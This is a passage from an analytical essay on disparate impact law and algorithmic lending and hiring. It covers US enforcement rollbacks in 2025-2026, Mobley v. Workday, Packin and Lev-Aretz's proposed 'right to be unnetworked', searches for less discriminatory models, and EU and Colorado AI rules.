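Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz mix up the two kinds of claim when they discuss proof. They say a plaintiff needs the code to detect "a prohibited human bias", which matters for disparate treatment. A disparate impact claim doesn't depend on anyone's bias, and a plaintiff can prove the gap between groups from the lender's decisions and each applicant's group, without the code. Access to the model matters more later, when the two sides argue about alternatives.

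### Are algorithms easier to sue than people?

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager accused of bias may lie or not know why one candidate seemed better than another. With a learning algorithm, an investigator can see which outcome the designers told it to predict and which past cases it learned from. The investigator can also change one fact about an applicant and run the program again. These tests can show whether a gap between groups comes from the chosen outcome, the data or differences that existed before anyone applied, even though reading the code cannot reveal everything a program will do.

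Kleinberg and colleagues say this argument depends on companies keeping the training data and every part of the system, and making them available for examination. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. The employment-law scholar Michael Selmi also holds that existing legal standards are adequate for algorithms.

Kim and Eisler go further and argue that disparate impact law works better for algorithms than for human decision-makers. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together, because thousands of managers had made their own decisions and no common practice tied the claims together. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, so the algorithm is the common practice. It can also be rerun with different inputs to test the company's justification and any alternative. Kim and Eisler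 add that courts have always judged opaque decisions by their results, since nobody can inspect a manager's mind either.

Packin and Lev-Aretz concede that no wave of successful lawsuits has followed, which they attribute to applicants' lack of information. Many applicants don't know that software assessed them, and those who do see only their own result.

Kim and Eisler's account of a single, consistent practice oversimplifies some real systems. In a case against Barcelona's job agency, for example, a court would still have to separate the software's role from the staff's. They also expect a company that cannot explain its model to struggle to justify it, but this is doubtful. Employers have long defended hiring tests by showing that scores match later job performance, and a lender can likewise compare an opaque model's predictions with actual repayments. Barocas and Selbst's worry therefore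 still holds, at least until a plaintiff can show that a fairer model would work as well.

Packin and Lev-Aretz's doubt about trade secrets looks overstated for disparate-impact claims. Their point that evidence of a gap rarely leads to reform holds up better, and the missing group data help to explain why. Whether an algorithm can be challenged at all now depends less on the technology than on the statute and who is suing.

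### What federal agencies have stopped enforcing

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

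On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's rules and guidance on disparate impact under Title VII are unconstitutional. According to an excerpt in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), the Office believes a gap should lead to liability only when it strongly suggests that someone discriminated on purpose. The postcode lender would not be liable under that standard, since its purpose was innocent. But the opinion does not change Title VII or end private lawsuits, as Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, and a later administration could reverse it.

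In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule on 22 April 2026 that removes the effects test from Regulation B and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise the test. The rule took effect on 21 July. The bureau adopted it as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau has also told Congress that it no longer uses disparate impact in supervision or enforcement.

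The legal argument is about wording. Title VII forbids employers to "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of race, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable. The Supreme Court has treated such phrases, which refer to an action's results, as a sign that Congress meant to allow disparate-impact claims. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids creditors to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" a protected trait. In its 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the CFPB concludes that this wording covers only disparate treatment. It adds that fear of impact claims may deter lenders from trying new methods, or push them to consider protected traits when they set policy.

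Opponents have two good replies. A Senate report on the 1976 version of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act said that courts could look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The Supreme Court has also allowed impact claims under the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans, which has no wording about results either. The CFPB answers that a committee report cannot override the text of a statute, and that the home-loan section is next to an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless unless impact claims existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no comparable exemption. The CFPB's argument is serious, but it rests on inferences from one neighbouring clause, and a court could reasonably rule either way.

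A court will have to decide. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May 2026, arguing that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent interpretation (*NFHA et al v. CFPB et al*, 2026). According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, so it applies while the case continues. The two sides are due to finish their written arguments on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the bureau.

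Even under the new rule, a lender may not deliberately use a neutral fact as a stand-in for race. The wording, quoted in the law firm Hinshaw's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*, covers proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming a group. It does not cover the case that most worried Packin and Lev-Aretz, in which a learning algorithm finds a proxy on its own and its developer wanted only accurate predictions.

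### What private plaintiffs and states can still bring

Applicants who are refused credit can still sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and ask the court to reject the bureau's reading. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that have found that the Act allows impact claims and two more that have assumed so without deciding, but it says none analysed the text closely. Mortgage applicants are in a stronger position because they can rely on the Fair Housing Act and the 2015 Supreme Court decision. Those refused an ordinary personal loan, the kind the social-media lenders offered, usually cannot rely on either.

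In employment, the leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley applied without success for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. One rejection came in less than an hour. In 2024 a federal court in California let him pursue impact claims against Workday itself, as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let him notify other rejected applicants aged 40 and over nationwide so they could join the age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she considered the system's effect on older applicants a common question, even though employers gave its recommendations different weight. Kim and Eisler point out that she called the system a "unified policy", which the women in the Wal-Mart case lacked.

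Workday then argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets employees, but not job applicants, bring impact claims. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, read the Act that way. Lin disagreed in 2026, as HR Dive reported, and by early July she had refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Claims under California law also survived. These rulings make it hard to argue that impact law doesn't cover algorithms, but they did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates. The national age claim could still fail on appeal if a higher court finds that job applicants can't bring impact claims under the Act, an issue unrelated to algorithms.

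States can also enforce their own laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules, so a lender that operates nationally cannot simply stop checking for unintended gaps.

Massachusetts had already acted against a lender's model in July 2025, when its attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student-loan company Earnest. Her office alleged that the company's model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had failed to test the model for such effects. A lender that uses a college's default rate, much like one that uses a postcode, judges applicants by the people around them. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether Earnest could have justified using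 the rate.

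## Which remedies did the authors propose, and how have they fared?

In the abstract of their 2018 chapter, Packin and Lev-Aretz call on scholars, companies and regulators to act, but name no rule, test or agency. They were much more specific about lending in their 2016 article, where they considered disclosure and disparate impact law as ways to regulate social-media lenders, found both inadequate, and proposed a new restriction on the use of social data.

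### Disclosure and reasons for refusal

A disclosure rule would make lenders tell applicants which online sources they had searched and which findings had affected the decision. Packin and Lev-Aretz agree that this would help, but they don't think it would be enough. American financial regulation has relied on disclosure since the Great Depression, with disappointing results. Long documents about mortgages, credit cards and payday loans have not helped people choose well, because people lack the time to read them or do not understand them. Even expert investors could not tell from detailed annual reports how risky some large banks were. Learning algorithms make the problem worse, since lenders may not fully understand the models they are describing. Packin and Lev-Aretz conclude that rules often work better when they change a company's incentives than when they only make it publish more.

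American lenders already have a narrower duty to explain their decisions, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that this applied even if they used complex algorithms, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. In a later circular, it addressed whether lenders using AI could simply tick reasons on its sample form. The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and the law firm WBK lists several items on the subject among those withdrawn.

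The statute still requires lenders to give reasons, but they no longer have the regulator's explanation of how that duty applies to learning algorithms. States may have little room to fill the gap. The Fair Credit Reporting Act bars them from adding requirements on certain subjects, including the duties of a company that turns someone down because of a credit report (CFPB notice, Federal Register, 2025).

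The lender with the postcode rule could easily comply by telling an applicant, "We refused you because of where you live." That reason is specific and true, but the applicant can do little about it short of moving. So Packin and Lev-Aretz were right that disclosure alone would fail, but it can fail even when the model is simple and the applicant reads the full explanation.

### The right to be unnetworked

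Packin and Lev-Aretz based their own proposal on a rule about medical information. A lender would predict repayment better if it knew that an applicant was terminally ill. Congress nevertheless restricted creditors' use of medical information in 2003, and regulators then wrote narrow exceptions. A 2008 law similarly protects genetic information in health insurance and employment. Packin and Lev-Aretz accept that social data may well predict repayment. These precedents support their argument that a society can still reject an accurate predictor on moral grounds.

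The right begins with a general ban on obtaining or using "social information" to judge creditworthiness. Packin and Lev-Aretz define this as data from a social network or the consumer about the consumer's past, present or future social ties, physical or online. It includes data about the social services that platforms provide to the consumer and payments for them, such as a LinkedIn Premium subscription. "Derivative social information" is the equivalent data about the ties of the consumer's contacts. The ban does not cover data from sales and payments that a social network merely handles.

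Under the rule, a lender may receive social information it did not ask for, but may use it only if one of five exceptions applies. It may never use or store derivative social information separately from the consumer's own.

| Exception | Condition |
|---|---|
| Guarantors | Someone with a personal tie to the borrower guarantees the loan |
| Legal compliance | Federal, state or local law requires the information |
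| Special credit programmes | A written plan identifies the "unscored" people the programme should benefit and sets the criteria |
| Fraud | The lender uses only what it needs to prevent or detect fraud, and may have to prove the need |
| Consumer's request | The consumer asks formally, the lender documents it, and the information can only help |

This right would not stop the postcode rule or prevent a lender from using the default rate at an applicant's college, as Earnest allegedly did, because neither requires information about the applicant's social ties. For the same reason, it would probably not protect the man in the 2016 article who lost $7,000 of credit because of where he shopped.

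The protection for friends is also incomplete. The ban on derivative information covers only its separate use, so a lender relying on an exception could apparently examine friends' ties alongside the applicant's without the friends' consent.

People without a credit history would fare better than under a complete ban. The exception for special programmes mentions students, immigrants, widows and people on low incomes, among others. But it refers to unscored consumers "with exceptional social standing", so it is unclear whether someone with no credit file and an ordinary social life would qualify.

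The exception for requests could also raise interest rates for people who keep their data private. Packin and Lev-Aretz say it would not harm them, because lenders could not hold their silence against them. But suppose unscored applicants default at an average rate of 10 per cent, and social data would show that half of them have a 6 per cent risk of default and half a 14 per cent risk. If the safer half ask the lender to look at their data and get cheaper loans, the remaining borrowers will default at an average rate of 14 per cent. The lender will have to raise their interest rate to cover its losses, even if it infers nothing from anyone's silence.

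Packin and Lev-Aretz offered the right as a first attempt, to be refined by others. The writer Wendy Grossman liked the proposal when they presented it at a New York Law School event in March 2016. In *Don't stand so close to me*, Grossman (2016) argued that people had not supplied their social data for credit scoring, so using it that way was a distinct change of use. She also compared the proposal to the right to silence, but it goes further than that because it would restrict the lender. A right to withhold one's Facebook password does little for borrowers if the lender can reject everyone who exercises it.

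### Changing the data instead of blocking it

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone doubts that blocking data can do much to stop a learning algorithm from discriminating. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* (2019), he describes an "endless line of proxies." If one is blocked, the algorithm finds another, and blocking them all would leave it with nothing to predict from. Many proxies also carry legitimate information. Education may reveal race in some places, but it also predicts job performance. Cofone thanks Lev-Aretz, among others, for comments on the article.

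Cofone does not reject blocking altogether, because a substitute proxy sometimes does less harm. Suppose an employer is prejudiced against Latinos and identifies them by their names. If CVs show only the initials of first names, the employer has to rely on surnames, and applicants with only a Spanish-sounding first name avoid the discrimination. In other cases, blocking harms different people. A lender that could no longer consider applicants' friends might give more weight to postcodes, and reject people whose friends would have helped them qualify.

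Cofone mainly proposes altering the training data before the program learns from them, so that they look as they would if society had been equal. The data would then deliberately misrepresent the real applicants. This makes sense where the records are unfair, for example because loan officers marked down one group. It makes less sense for the postcode rule, where the default rates are correct. Editing the records for postcode X until the lender approved everyone would halve the lender's profit and make it no better at telling good borrowers from bad ones. Somebody would also have to decide what the data would look like in a fair society.

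Altering the data would not achieve everything Packin and Lev-Aretz wanted. They also hoped to protect friends' privacy and to stop borrowers from dropping poorer friends, but a lender using even carefully adjusted data would still be examining borrowers' friendships.

### Their later work

In *Algorithmic Analysis of Social Behavior for Profiling, Ranking, and Assessment*, Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz (2020) moved from lending to "people-scoring", ranking individuals by their social, reputational and behavioural attributes. They argue that Western democracies, despite their legal safeguards, are closer to this than they seem to believe. If so, a right that binds only lenders is too narrow, because employers and insurers can look at the same data.

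Packin and Lev-Aretz wrote about credit again in 2024, in *Crypto-Native Credit Score* and *Decentralized Credit Scores*, according to Baruch College's publication list. Such scores can draw on a cryptocurrency wallet's transaction history. The right to be unnetworked would probably not cover that history, because it records payments. A rule tied to one type of data can quickly become outdated as the market changes.

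Packin also wrote about second opinions in consumer finance (2020) and disability discrimination by AI systems (2021). The 2016 proposal would do little about either issue. An applicant gains nothing by going to a second lender that buys the same score, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not list disability among its prohibited grounds for discrimination.

### A duty to look for a fairer model

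Another remedy would leave lenders free to choose their data but make them look for a less discriminatory alternative. It relies on the fact that different models can be equally accurate. Suppose 100 good borrowers are split evenly between groups A and B, and two models each wrongly refuse 10 of them. The first model refuses two from group A and eight from group B, so it approves 96 per cent of A and 84 per cent of B. The second refuses five from each group, so it approves 90 per cent of both.

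Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, conclude that a company whose model disadvantages a group can almost always find a fairer one that is just as accurate. The law generally expects the plaintiff to identify the fairer model, but they would require the company to show that it had searched for one. Plaintiffs lack the data and the money to search, they argue, while developers already try many versions of a model to find the most accurate. Some appeals courts put a similar burden on employers in the early 1970s.

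A company would have to find out or estimate which group each applicant belongs to, measure the gap between groups before and after launch, search for alternatives, and have a process for adopting one. It would be expected to spend more when the gap was larger, and to make any change that paid for itself. The postcode lender would therefore have to check rent records, since retraining its model on postcodes alone cannot help, but checking the records raises both its profit and group B's approvals.

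Industry cooperation has had one well-documented trial, in which the online lender Upstart voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants. It then tested every possible subset of the model's inputs, adjusted the training settings, and found several alternatives with smaller gaps. The monitor considered their performance close enough to the original model's because the difference was within the margin of uncertainty. Upstart argued that switching would reduce its models' accuracy too much and rejected the monitor's method, so the two did not agree on a remedy. The work took almost two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

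### How far can a search go?

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when equal approval rates must cost a company something. They measure a model's value as *U* = TPR − *λ* × FPR. For a lender, TPR is the share of good borrowers it approves, FPR is the share of bad borrowers it approves, and *λ* sets how much the bad loans matter. A rule with equal approval rates and at least the same value exists if, and only if, the current model's value is no higher than

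*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, *λn*₂/*n*₋) × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of good and bad borrowers, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the groups' repayment rates, with *r*₁ the higher.

In the postcode example, 910 of the 1,000 applicants would repay. The lender breaks even at a 10 per cent default rate, so a bad loan costs nine times what a good one earns, and *λ* is 0.89. The threshold *U*\* is then 0.98, and the postcode rule scores 0.22. Both figures are also shares of the profit that a lender with perfect foresight would make. Such a lender could equalise approvals by turning away 18 good borrowers from group A, which would reduce its profit by 2 per cent.

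The lender therefore cannot argue that fairness and profit must conflict. But the theorem only shows that a better rule exists, and a lender that knows only postcodes cannot find it. Laufer and colleagues give the same warning about their result.

They also point out that a plaintiff can almost always construct a model that beats the company's on existing records, for example by approving exactly those past borrowers who are known to have repaid. That model would be useless for new applicants. Developers normally detect this problem by testing a model on data they kept back, but by the time of a trial no such data remain, so a court would have to judge whether the plaintiff's model could reasonably be expected to work in future. Finding the fairest possible model is also NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case quickly, but a company with full information about its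 applicants could still get very close.

The gains in their experiments were modest. On a standard data set about Americans' incomes, choosing the fairest of 100 similar models cut the gap in selection rates on new data by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, but some of these choices also made the predictions less useful. On a smaller German credit data set, where the gap was already tiny, they found no significant improvement.

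Companies have complained that such a search could go on for ever. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for when to stop. A developer sets the cost of training another model and the value of reducing the gap, then stops when the expected benefit no longer covers the cost. Their method calculates an upper limit on that benefit, which the company could show to a court. On public credit and housing data, each new model after about the sixtieth improved the result by only hundredths of a percentage point. This kind of search is cheap but soon yields little, and larger improvements have to come from better data or from predicting a different outcome.

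Many lenders already do some of this work. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a compliance team. Lenders often sort possible inputs into green, yellow and red lists, and they test their riskiest models for disparate impact, but their searches for alternatives vary widely. The interviews don't establish how much these procedures have narrowed any gap.

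The main reason for the work was supervision. Financial regulators can send examiners to a lender without waiting for a complaint, whereas the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints. This difference supports Packin and Lev-Aretz's call for regulatory attention and makes the CFPB's decision to stop examining lenders for disparate impact more serious than the loss of a few lawsuits.

### Binding rules in Europe and Colorado

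The European Union's AI Act has banned some social scoring since 2 February 2025. The ban covers public bodies and companies that use AI to score people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies when the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. A lender that rejected people because of their friendships might well break the ban, but ordinary credit scoring based on financial records remains legal.

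The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive comes closer to the right to be unnetworked. It excludes social networks as an external source for checking whether someone can afford a loan, and member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026.

The AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals as "high-risk" unless it is used to detect fraud, an exception that Packin and Lev-Aretz also made. Developers will have to examine their training data for bias, document their systems and allow for human oversight. These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could help lenders compare how their models treat different groups.

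Colorado has retreated further, repealing its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess high-risk systems every year. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff reports that it also drops the annual assessments and that only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

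The replacement applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the company x.AI delays it. According to another law firm, Constangy, it focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Apart from human review, this is largely the disclosure approach that Packin and Lev-Aretz thought inadequate on its own. Human review could help an applicant from postcode X only if the reviewer asks for better evidence, such as rent records, because a reviewer who applies the same cut-off to the same facts will refuse the loan again.
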